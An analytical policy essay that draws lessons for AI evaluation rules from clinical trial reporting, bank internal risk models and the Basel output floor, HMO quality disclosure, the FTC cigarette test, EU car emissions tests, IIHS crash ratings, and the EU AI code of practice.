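US law requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the final data on the main outcome. Congress passed the law in 2007, but the FDA could not fine anyone for breaking it until a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Many researchers still post their results late or never do. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* also notes that the reporting requirements don't apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024.

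A register that relies on good practice instead of law can end up missing most results, as British universities' trials show. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials had no results on the register more than 395 days after finishing. These were about 90% of the trials due to report, though some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. Only 26 trials met the World Health Organization's reporting standard. US law appeared to require results from just 4 of the trials, although a court ruling that year extended the law to older trials and so probably raised the number.

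Much of this non-reporting looks like neglect, which is easier to fix than concealment. Stanford University had poor reporting rates until it began sending regular compliance reports to department heads and set up a central office to help. Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018), in *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, describe a "dramatic turnaround" within 17 months, though they work at Stanford's medical school and so are assessing their own institution. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argues more generally that reporting rules need audits and that individuals should be accountable for missing results.

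Researchers who do report may still report something other than what they planned. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) monitored new trials in five leading medical journals that had all endorsed a standard for correct reporting. They compared each article with the trial's registered plan or protocol and wrote to the journal whenever the two didn't match.

Of 67 trials, 58 were judged to be misreported. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that 354 planned outcomes were missing from the articles and 357 undeclared new ones were added, an average of more than five of each per trial. The counts combine main and minor outcomes, so they don't show how often the headline result changed. The register made the changes visible, but the journals published the articles anyway, despite having promised to prevent such changes.

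Medicine has three advantages over AI testing. Clinical trials are harder to run in secret. Outcomes such as death and heart attack mean much the same today as they did in 1975, so an agreed list of outcomes can last for decades. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market if the company measures the wrong thing.

Medicine's rules could fail if they were copied without adjusting for the speed of AI testing. A 21-day grace period for registering a trial is harmless when the trial takes three years, but an AI developer with the same grace period could run a test in an afternoon, read the score, and decide three weeks later whether to register the test.

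### Banks that estimated their own risks

A bank lends mostly other people's money. To protect depositors and taxpayers, regulators make it fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The rules come from the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad classes and gave each a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so €100 million of loans weighted at 100% required €8 million.

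These weights were the same for every bank, but they were crude. Suppose a bank can lend €100 million to a sound manufacturer at 4% interest or to a shaky one at 7%. Both borrowers are companies, so either loan requires €8 million of capital. This gives the bank a reason to choose the riskier loan, a practice economists call regulatory arbitrage.

Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks either keep the fixed weights or use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

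Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved it for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans for which its estimate determined the capital requirement, and others for which it made the same kind of estimate but still used the fixed weights. These are the averages for 2008 to 2012.

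| | Loans still under fixed weights | Loans under the bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that actually defaulted | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate charged | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks' estimates were slightly too pessimistic when they had no effect on capital, but about a third too low under the model-based system, where a low estimate saved the banks money. Differences between borrowers can't explain this, because when two banks lent to the same company in the same year, one under each system, the estimate under the model-based system was still 22–29% lower.

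The error was also largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where underestimating risk was most profitable because the formula reduces required capital fastest at low default rates. In the safest-rated quarter of loans, banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than better-funded banks for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

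They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they discuss an innocent explanation that resembles selecting a low test score. When several banks assess the same company, the one with the most optimistic estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan. The estimates for new loans will then be too low on average, even if every bank is honest. The understatement was indeed worse for loans granted just after the reform than for those granted just before it, and banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing loans.

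Behn and colleagues think the banks knew their risk estimates were too low, because they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. This is suggestive, but the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The evidence that the estimates were too low is much stronger than the evidence that the banks understated them deliberately.

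The models may also have failed because regulators made banks stick to approved versions, which then went out of date. This possibility bears directly on codification. Behn and colleagues tested it by comparing two forms of the model-based approach. In one, banks estimated only the chance of default. In the other, they had more freedom because they also estimated the likely size of the loss, among other things. The banks with more freedom reported lower overall risk but had higher losses. The comparison rests mostly on simple averages, but it provides no evidence that more flexibility would have helped.

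The banks' approved models separated borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't slightly better than the models still awaiting approval did, but they got the overall level of risk wrong. An AI developer's own tests might similarly be good for ranking its models by danger but poor for measuring how dangerous each one is.

The supervisors inspected the models before approving them, and banks had to validate them every year. But supervisors assessed each model separately and did not see the interest rates. The pattern became clear only when researchers pooled hundreds of thousands of loan records from all the banks. An independent evaluator who reviews one AI company's testing at a time could miss a shared bias for the same reason.

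### A floor under the banks' own models

The fixed weights rewarded risky lending, and the banks' own models produced estimates that were too low. The Basel Committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was to keep both and limit the gap between them. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets out the rule, known as the output floor:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of M and 0.725 × S

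Under the Basel III output floor, a bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with the approaches it has chosen, including its own models, and once with the standard approaches. It must use the first total or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher. In the Basel Committee's example, the totals are 76 and 140. Since 72.5% of 140 is 101.5, the bank must use 101.5 and hold about a third more capital than the first total would require. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, the floor caps the possible saving from internal models at 27.5%.

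An equivalent rule for AI would let developers design their own tests but limit how far their scores could fall below those from a shared test. Suppose a model scores 60 on a shared virus test and 35, a more reassuring score, on the developer's own version. If the minimum were 72.5% of the shared score, the percentage used for banks, officials would treat the model's score as 43.5. The percentage would be arbitrary, since test scores don't add up as money does, but officials wouldn't have to decide which test was right.

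The floor also has weaknesses. It applies to a bank's total, so a very low estimate for one class of assets can go uncorrected if the estimates for others are cautious. In the committee's example, the bank's model reduces one class from 32 to 5. A bank that has hit the floor also has the same incentive that fixed weights created before, because its capital requirement now depends on them.

The 72.5% floor also permits moderate understatement of risk. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' own models and about 62% for loans under the fixed system. The first is roughly 80% of the second, so an average bank would have met the floor while underestimating defaults by a third. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans and the 2017 reforms also changed other rules, for example by setting a stricter minimum for the default estimates.

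There is little evidence yet of the output floor's effects, because governments have been slow to impose it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Transitional arrangements* scheduled the floor to rise from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. The EU is taking until 2033 to phase it in. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that it would eventually raise European banks' risk charges by an average of 8%.

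By 2026 American regulators had rejected the agreed floor, which left the EU to decide whether to bind its own banks more tightly (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*). In October the French banking regulator called for permanent changes to the EU's version, which Finnish and Dutch supervisors resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that one option, making the EU's temporary concessions permanent, would give banks the largest reduction by 2033.

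French banks had long objected that a single standard is inaccurate because it ignores national differences in the risk of assets such as mortgages (Zawya, *New bank rules are kind without being weak*). The deputy head of the French regulator now argues that the output floor is no longer needed, because supervisors have already dealt with the variation between banks by reviewing and repairing their models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

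He may be right, but those reviews, which the European Central Bank launched in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Few governments could assign that many qualified people to checking AI evaluations, and enforcing a floor takes fewer.

In both banking and AI, a company estimates a risk that falls largely on other people, and a high estimate costs it money. But default is a well-defined event that happened to more than 2% of these loans every year, so researchers could eventually find out whose estimates were wrong. Pandemics are too rare to check a developer's estimate of pandemic risk in the same way. The nearest substitute is to test the model again later with better elicitation, which measures what the model can do rather than the harm that results. AI regulators would therefore find a similar bias harder to detect than bank supervisors did, who missed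 it for years.

### Health plans that stopped publishing

In the 1990s, American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which insure their members and arrange their care, had a shared set of quality measures called HEDIS. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits HMOs, specified how to calculate each measure. For breast screening, for example, an HMO took a sample of women aged 52 to 69 who had been members for at least a year and counted how many had received a mammogram in the past two years.

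Health plans calculated their own scores, subject to outside audit, though some plans' data went unaudited in the early years. Plans could also choose whether to rely on their administrative records alone or to search patients' charts for treatments the records had missed. Searching the charts usually gave a higher score. Above all, a plan could refuse to publish its results and still receive accreditation.

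In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002) followed the plans that published scores in 1997 and 1998 to see which ones stopped a year later. They telephoned the plans that had disappeared from the data to rule out mergers and name changes.

| | Plans publishing in 1997 | Plans publishing in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
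| Plans | 329 | 292 |
| Stopped publishing the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds of stopping, lowest-scoring third compared with highest | 3.6 times | 5.7 times |

The odds ratios are imprecise, particularly the second, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 17.7. But the direction was the same in both years and for most of the individual measures.

Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still collected them and sent them privately to the accrediting body, so the cost of measurement does not explain most of the withdrawals. Developers on Chatbot Arena could similarly withdraw the scores of private entries.

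Such withdrawals also distort the average. Suppose 100 strong plans have vaccinated 75% of their 13-year-olds and 100 weak plans have vaccinated 32%, which is close to the real averages for the best and worst thirds in 1997. The overall average is 53.5%. If 30 of the strong plans and 60 of the weak ones stop publishing, the published average rises to 59%, even though no more children have been vaccinated.

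McCormick and colleagues could not see the scores that plans withheld, so they used the previous year's scores instead. They think this makes the link between low scores and withholding look weaker than it was, because a plan that had improved would probably have continued to publish. They also had no direct evidence of why executives withheld scores, and some executives may have distrusted the data or expected an unfair comparison. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported critics' objection that the findings rested on old data. The rate of withdrawal had halved by the second year, so the problem may have been shrinking, although low-scoring plans were still more likely to withdraw.

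Of the three fields, this one was governed most like AI. The companies ran a shared test themselves, used good scores in their marketing, and faced few consequences for withholding bad ones. AI developers would have the same arrangement if they agreed on a common virology protocol but could still withhold their scores. McCormick and colleagues concluded that disclosure should be mandatory.

Mandatory disclosure does not ensure that anyone uses the results. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, mailed report cards on its health plans to 40 million people in 1999 and 2000. Dafny and Dranove found that the cards affected which plans people joined, but only through the member satisfaction scores. The mammography rate made no difference to enrolment, although it was more informative about the medical care. Publishing a virology score would likewise put little pressure on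 an AI developer unless a regulator read it and could act on it.

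## Other industries: how fixed tests aged

A fixed measure can itself do harm, as the first bank risk weights did by rewarding risky lending. The strongest support for the ossification worry is probably a machine test for cigarettes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, endorsed from 1966 to 2008. How much harm the test did depends on what companies would have told smokers without it, and the decade before the test gives some idea.

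### Tar claims before the official test

In the early 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and American cigarette companies began to promote filters. FTC guidelines of 1955 barred companies from calling a brand low in tar or nicotine without scientific proof, but let them advertise filters. Filter brands grew from 10% of the market in 1954 to about 35% in 1957, although many produced at least as much tar as unfiltered brands.

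In 1957, Consumer Reports and Reader's Digest began regularly publishing laboratory measurements of each brand's tar and nicotine. Companies changed their tobacco and filters and advertised the new figures, and the FTC tolerated this advertising for about three years. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) cites estimates that the nicotine in the average cigarette sold fell. Tar probably fell roughly in proportion.

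| Year | Average nicotine per cigarette | What companies advertised |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 3.01 mg | Filters and taste |
| 1957 | 2.76 mg | Tar and nicotine figures, as the new measurements appeared |
| 1958 | 2.22 mg | Tar and nicotine figures |
| 1959 | 1.82 mg | Tar and nicotine figures |
| 1960 | 1.93 mg | Filters and taste, after the FTC negotiated a ban on the figures |

Calfee, an FTC economist who thought his agency had mostly slowed progress, concludes that competition produced reliable measurements without government help. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* gives the FTC staff's view of the same "tar derby", which is that many inconsistent claims left consumers unable to compare brands. Calfee has the better evidence about the figures themselves, because the magazines used established laboratories, which companies sometimes used too. But he admits that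 the estimates of average content are of uncertain quality, and frightening news about cancer was also pushing smokers towards weaker brands.

But the news can't fully explain the rapid improvement. In 1960 the FTC persuaded the companies to stop advertising tar and nicotine, because smokers would take a low figure as a health claim, which was unproven. The rapid improvement then stopped, even though the news got worse, with a damning British report in 1962 and an American one in 1964. Reader's Digest reported in 1963 that filter cigarettes were substantially the same as two years before.

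### Designing cigarettes for a machine

By 1966 most public health officials believed that less tar meant less harm, and the FTC reversed its policy. It told companies they could state a brand's tar and nicotine levels if they measured them by one standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method. In 1967 it opened a laboratory to do the testing itself. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. In 1970 the main companies agreed among themselves to print the ratings in their advertisements, though the FTC never required it.

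The FTC knew that no two people smoke alike. It wanted a fair comparison between brands, which its test provides as long as each person smokes every brand the same way. Someone who switches from a cigarette rated at 20 mg of tar to one rated at 10 mg would then take in half as much.

Companies broke this relationship when they redesigned cigarettes to lower the rating. They put tiny holes around the filter, so that air diluted each puff, and used paper that burned faster, so that the machine took fewer puffs. Puff counts would have helped to reveal this, and Kozlowski has examined why the FTC failed to preserve them. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, and some covered the holes with their lips or fingers. In one study that Calfee cites, nicotine ratings differed between brands by as much as a factor of seven, but the amount smokers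 absorbed differed by only 30–40%.

A cap on an AI agent's computing power can mislead officials in much the same way as the fixed puff.

### Forty years without a new protocol

The FTC had several chances to change the test. In 1977 the cigarette company Lorillard pointed out that the machine held some cigarettes so deeply that it blocked their ventilation holes. The FTC asked for comments and then kept the old insertion depth, partly because a new one would cause "a lack of continuity with previous test results". It also had no evidence that another depth would be closer to how people smoke.

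A worse problem appeared in 1981, when Brown & Williamson introduced Barclay, a brand with air channels in its filter. The machine rated it at 1 mg of tar. Competitors complained that the channels stayed open in the machine but not between a smoker's lips. The FTC withdrew the rating and estimated that the true figure was between 3 and 7 mg. The FTC then asked whether it should reform the whole test. Health charities wanted more research into how people smoked, while three large companies argued that smokers' behaviour was irrelevant to the method. Some evidence at the time suggested that lower tar had reduced deaths from lung cancer, so the FTC was reluctant to abandon the ratings, and it left the puffing protocol unchanged.

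In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory to save money, and the tobacco industry's own laboratory took over most of the testing under FTC supervision. Ten years later the FTC proposed adding a second, more intensive smoking procedure, so that each brand would have a range instead of a single number (Oncology News International, *FTC Wants New Cigarette Tests*). The companies defended the existing method, and even public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review.

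When that review came out in 2001, its experts had found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC did not withdraw its guidance until 2008. It explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it lacked the scientific expertise to design a test and that scientists had not agreed on a replacement. The four main companies wanted to keep the old method until there was a new one, and Philip Morris warned of another "tar derby" of competing tar claims.

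According to FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz, the companies' research had shown decades earlier that lower ratings did not mean less smoke for the smoker, but they never gave this research to the agency. A rule requiring companies to report any internal result that contradicted the official one might have ended the test much sooner.

### Worse than the claims it replaced?

The official test probably did more harm than the rival claims of the late 1950s. Companies had made the earlier reductions by using tobacco with less tar and nicotine and by trapping more of both in the filter. Smokers can't undo those changes by covering the air holes in the filter. Under the official test, another fall of about 40% took from 1967 to 1981, and much of the later part of that fall came only from diluting the smoke with air.

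A government agency also appeared to approve of the ratings, which may have persuaded some smokers to switch brands instead of quitting. The FTC (1999) itself cited studies suggesting that changes in smoking behaviour and cigarette design had increased a type of cancer deeper in the lung.

This judgement is uncertain, because the earlier competition lasted only about three years. Private laboratories also used smoking machines, and ventilated filters would have produced misleading readings on them too. The experts' finding in 2001 also covers the reductions of the 1950s, so those may not have saved many lives either. But the private testers had shown they could adapt. When the FTC considered a new measuring method in 1958 and dropped it, the publisher of Consumer Reports adopted the method and rescaled its old figures to match.

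The ban of 1960, not the official test, directly ended the tar derby, and the test revived competition after several quiet years. In 1967 the test may well have been better than saying nothing, and it might be judged less harshly if the FTC had withdrawn it in the 1980s, when the problems with compensation were already clear.

### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators had a similar problem with cars, but they replaced the test. Since 2009 the EU has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in an official laboratory test. A petrol or diesel car's emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so a test that understates fuel use also understates emissions.

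The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that favours stricter emission rules, has tracked the gap for cars sold since 2001, measured as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure. Its latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), combines fuel logs that German drivers share on a website with readings from meters in the cars. The table also includes results from the ICCT's earlier reports.

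| Type and year of car | Source of road data | Official test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, 2001 | Drivers' logs | Old | 4% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2016 | Drivers' logs | Old | 37% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | Drivers' logs | New | 8% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2022 | Drivers' logs | New | 14% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2021 | Meters in cars | New | 18% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2023 | Meters in cars | New | 19% |
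| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | Meters in cars | New | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | Meters in cars | New | 401% |

Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, the gap grew by about two percentage points a year. A car sold in 2016 would burn roughly a third more fuel on the road than a 2001 car with the same official rating. Auto Express reported that the council's 2017 edition, which drew on more data sources, put the gap at 42%, up from 9% in 2001. The increase is the same 33 points, though the starting points differ.

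Carmakers probably caused much of this by learning to exploit the tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Europe would not necessarily have been better off without an official test, because a carmaker free to choose its own route, speed and temperature could have advertised an even more flattering figure. A shared test also let researchers measure how the error was growing, which would have been very hard if every company had used a different method.

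From September 2017 a new procedure, the WLTP, gradually replaced the old one. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT expected it to cut the gap by about half but warned that new loopholes might let the gap grow again. Both predictions seem to have been right, although the first was too cautious. The gap in the drivers' logs fell to about 8% for cars sold in 2018. It had risen to 14.1% for those sold in 2022, according to ICCT (2024). Díaz and colleagues, who changed some of the calculations to match the European Commission's, give a lower figure of 11–12% for 2021 to 2023 but also find a gradual rise.

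### What the meters in cars revealed

The EU also required ongoing checks on the new test. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry devices that record distance and fuel use, and the Commission must use the data to ensure that the official values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. For cars registered in 2021, the Commission's first report found a gap between real-world and official CO2 emissions of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

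Díaz and colleagues weighted data from about 7.8 million cars by each model's sales and found a gap of about 18% for both fuels in 2021, rising to 19% in 2023. Without the weighting, the 2023 gap is about 23%, so the rise could be larger than the table shows. The meters cover only 13% of the cars sold in 2023, compared with 42% for 2021. The meters give higher figures than the drivers' logs partly because they also cover company cars, while people who keep logs mostly drive private ones.

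These errors are modest next to those for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, and regulators then combine them using an assumed share of electric driving, called the utility factor:

official emissions = U × emissions on battery + (1 − U) × emissions on fuel

Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on fuel. If regulators assume that drivers use the battery for 80% of the distance, the official figure is 30 grams. If drivers actually use it for 40%, the true figure is 90 grams, three times as high, even if the laboratory work was flawless.

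Drivers charge plug-in hybrids less than regulators assumed, and the engine often runs even in electric mode (newmobility.news, 2026). Plug-in hybrids sold in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure. Those sold in 2024 emitted about six times theirs, 145 grams on the road compared with an official 24 grams, according to data from 220,000 cars described in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026).

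Partly because of this error, official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Almost all the real reduction came from people buying electric cars. Among the other cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

The monitoring exposed a large error within a few years, but correcting it has been harder. The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025, and a further reduction was due to start on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 formula for long-range plug-in hybrids until 2030 and using data from the road after that. It wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency", as Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. This was also one of the FTC's reasons for not changing its smoking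 machine test.

The campaign group Transport & Environment reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that carmakers had lobbied against the correction. LeRaffl (2026) calculates in *Good on Paper* that a manufacturer selling a million cars would owe €475 million for missing its target by five grams. A technical committee is due to vote on the freeze on 8 December.

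### A crash test that changed

American crash ratings have a better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, publishes ratings that carmakers have no legal duty to earn. Its older frontal test struck a large part of a car's front, and a government test struck the full width. By 2012, the institute's president told Automotive Fleet, most carmakers designed their cars to do very well on both tests, but nobody had dealt with crashes that hit only the front corner. These made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats.

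That year the institute added a test of this "small overlap" crash. In the test, a car going 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Most of the crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, misses the barrier. Insurance Journal (2012) lists the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury models.

| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
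| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Audi A4, Lexus ES |

The institute chose these cars because luxury models tend to get new safety features first, so the results suggested that ordinary cars would do badly too. IIHS says it was the first organisation other than a carmaker to use the test for consumer ratings in the United States and Europe. Volvo, whose S60 had the strongest structure of the 11, had been running similar tests for years, and the other carmakers were free to do the same.

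Carmakers responded quickly once the ratings were public. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

The institute also checked whether the improvement extended to the side it wasn't testing. It took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger well enough for a good rating. In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger side as well.

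Comparing the two sides of these SUVs gives rare evidence of what carmakers would have done without the test. Both sides had the same designers and budget and had to guard against the same kind of crash, but the tested side was usually safer. Some companies may have strengthened both sides because of the test, in which case the comparison understates the test's benefit. There is little sign that the test made the passenger side less safe. The result also shows how narrowly companies can respond to a fixed test, even when the untested danger is a mirror image of the tested one.

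AI regulators could use the institute's remedy against developers that train for a compulsory test. They could occasionally give models a task similar to the official one, and add it to the test if the models do much worse on it.

### Is government too slow to revise its rules?

The institute is private and can change a test when it likes. Many American lawyers believe government agencies can't, because hearings, cost reviews and the threat of lawsuits have made rulemaking so laborious. They call this the ossification thesis, and for a long time they supported it mainly with examples.

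Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested statistically whether additional procedures hold agencies back. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they looked at rules from across the federal government and found little evidence that they do. Some procedures were associated with faster rulemaking. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that it could still issue plenty of rules, and fairly quickly.

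The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied the same year in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that most of the rules in their data were minor, whereas the thesis concerns the few that are expensive and controversial. Counting finished rules also misses those an agency never tried to write because it expected years of trouble.

The two sides may be describing different kinds of rule, and the history of the cigarette test has examples of both. The FTC added carbon monoxide to its measurements in 1980, but never managed to change how the machine puffed, a change that would have altered the ratings companies advertised. Procedure doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since the FTC withdrew its guidance only about four months after proposing to do so in July 2008. It had spent the preceding decades waiting for evidence and for experts to agree.

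For AI, replacing test questions that have leaked into training data would probably be a routine revision, and a law could let an agency's technical staff do it without a new round of rulemaking. Raising a cap on computing power would be contentious under any procedure if it pushed several companies' models over a threshold.

### Why some tests aged better

| | Cigarettes | European cars | US crash ratings |
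|---|---|---|---|
| Who could revise the test | The FTC, which lacked the scientific expertise | EU institutions, under pressure from carmakers | The IIHS, on its own |
| How often it changed | Carbon monoxide added in 1980, but the same puffs for four decades | New test in 2017, new plug-in formula in 2025, next revision in doubt | New frontal test in 2012, passenger side added in 2017 |
| Whether real-world data checked it | Only occasional studies of smokers | Drivers' logs, then meters in new cars from 2021 | Records of deaths and injuries in crashes |
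| Whether firms could add their own tests | Yes, but they mostly advertised the official ratings | Yes, but only official figures count towards the limits | Yes, and Volvo did |

The freedom to run extra tests made the least difference. Cigarette companies learned from their own tests that the official ratings were misleading, and did not tell the public. Most carmakers did not prepare for small overlap crashes until someone else published test results. If a law lets AI developers exceed a minimum, some will, but the others won't necessarily follow, and the public may not learn what the extra tests find.

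Real-world data mattered much more. The IIHS knew which crashes its older test had missed because it had data on how people were dying. The FTC had no routine measure of what smokers inhaled, so each dispute about its smoking machine became an argument over a few studies. AI regulators are somewhere between the two. They may learn from real attacks that a hacking test is too easy, but for biological weapons they would have to check the old test against newer, more thorough ones.

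However, data alone did not get the plug-in formula corrected on time. The Commission has readings from hundreds of thousands of these cars and a revision date already in its rules, but it still proposed a delay. A carmaker can owe hundreds of millions of euros because of an official emissions figure, whereas a poor crash rating only loses it customers. By the same reasoning, an AI test that decides whether a company may release its model will be harder to update than one whose results it only has to publish.

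The IIHS also kept its older test when it added the small overlap test, so it never had to choose between a better measure and a continuous record. The FTC and the Commission treated continuity as a reason to keep a formula they knew was flawed. An AI agency could run the old and new versions of a test side by side for a year. This would cost more, but it would show how much of a change in scores came from the models and how much from the test.

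## Laws on frontier AI: what they fix and what the first reports show

The EU's formula for plug-in hybrids became hard to correct partly because carmakers' fines depend on it. The first laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly avoid this problem by leaving the tests to developers. The laws name risks, set rules for reports and require companies to be honest about their own safety frameworks. An American executive order does specify a test, but developers can decline to take it.

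| What the rule fixes | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks to be tested | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Three kinds of catastrophe | Hacking |
| The form of the report | A detailed report to the regulator and, usually, a public summary | A public summary | Agencies assess models internally |
| The method | General standards of quality | Left to the developer | Agencies decide, in secret |
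| The questions and scoring | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Agencies decide, in secret |
| The pass mark | The developer sets and justifies its own | The developer sets its own | A classified threshold for early government access |
| Whether it is binding | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is not | Yes | No |

### Europe's moving standard

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Future of Life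 Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, and look for others: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, gives question sets, uplift studies and adversarial testing only as examples. A developer could test for virus risk with written questions or with volunteers in a laboratory, if it could defend the choice.

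The rules on elicitation are tighter. Developers must at least match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model. If terrorists could cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing, the developer must account for that, which Meta did not do when it tested Llama 3. Testers also need enough time, which the code suggests is 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

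The code's "state of the art" standard answers much of the ossification objection. The glossary defines the phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", so when someone publishes a better elicitation method, the duty becomes stricter without an amendment. The code requires such improvements, while a fixed test loses accuracy because its rules forbid them.

But a developer and a regulator can easily disagree about where the forefront is. In the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), reviewers compared eight companies' published reports with the code's requirements. They recorded that Anthropic had used flexible token limits in hacking tests and allowed five attempts in some biology tests, but they had no official number of attempts to compare with those five.

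Developers can also depart from established methods. A recital says that if a company achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently by other means, its method should be considered for wider adoption. The code does list specific measures for protecting models from theft, but a company may substitute others that meet the same objective and must explain them in its report to the regulator. For evaluations, the company must keep a justification of its chosen methods in case the regulator asks for it.

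The code also requires a developer to update its report if evaluation methods improve materially or a serious incident casts doubt on the report's conclusions. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The chairs who led the drafting recommended reviewing the code itself on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. Two years may be short enough for a text made up mostly of general duties, though it would be far too long for a list of virology questions.

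The threshold that determines which models are covered, 10²⁵ operations, has become outdated faster than the duties. The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the threshold, which had applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon apply to hundreds.

### What the regulator sees and the public does not

The code greatly reduces selective reporting, but only to the Commission's AI Office. A developer must send the Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and explain how it elicited and scored them. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, much as Bowen and colleagues recommended. A company that ran eight virus tests would have to send the Office all eight results, so the Office would know how many tests the company ran, whereas readers of a system card have to guess.

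The word "relevant" is a weakness because the developer is the first to judge what is relevant. The code doesn't require the developer to register a test before running it, so a quick test that an engineer ran and discarded could still go unreported.

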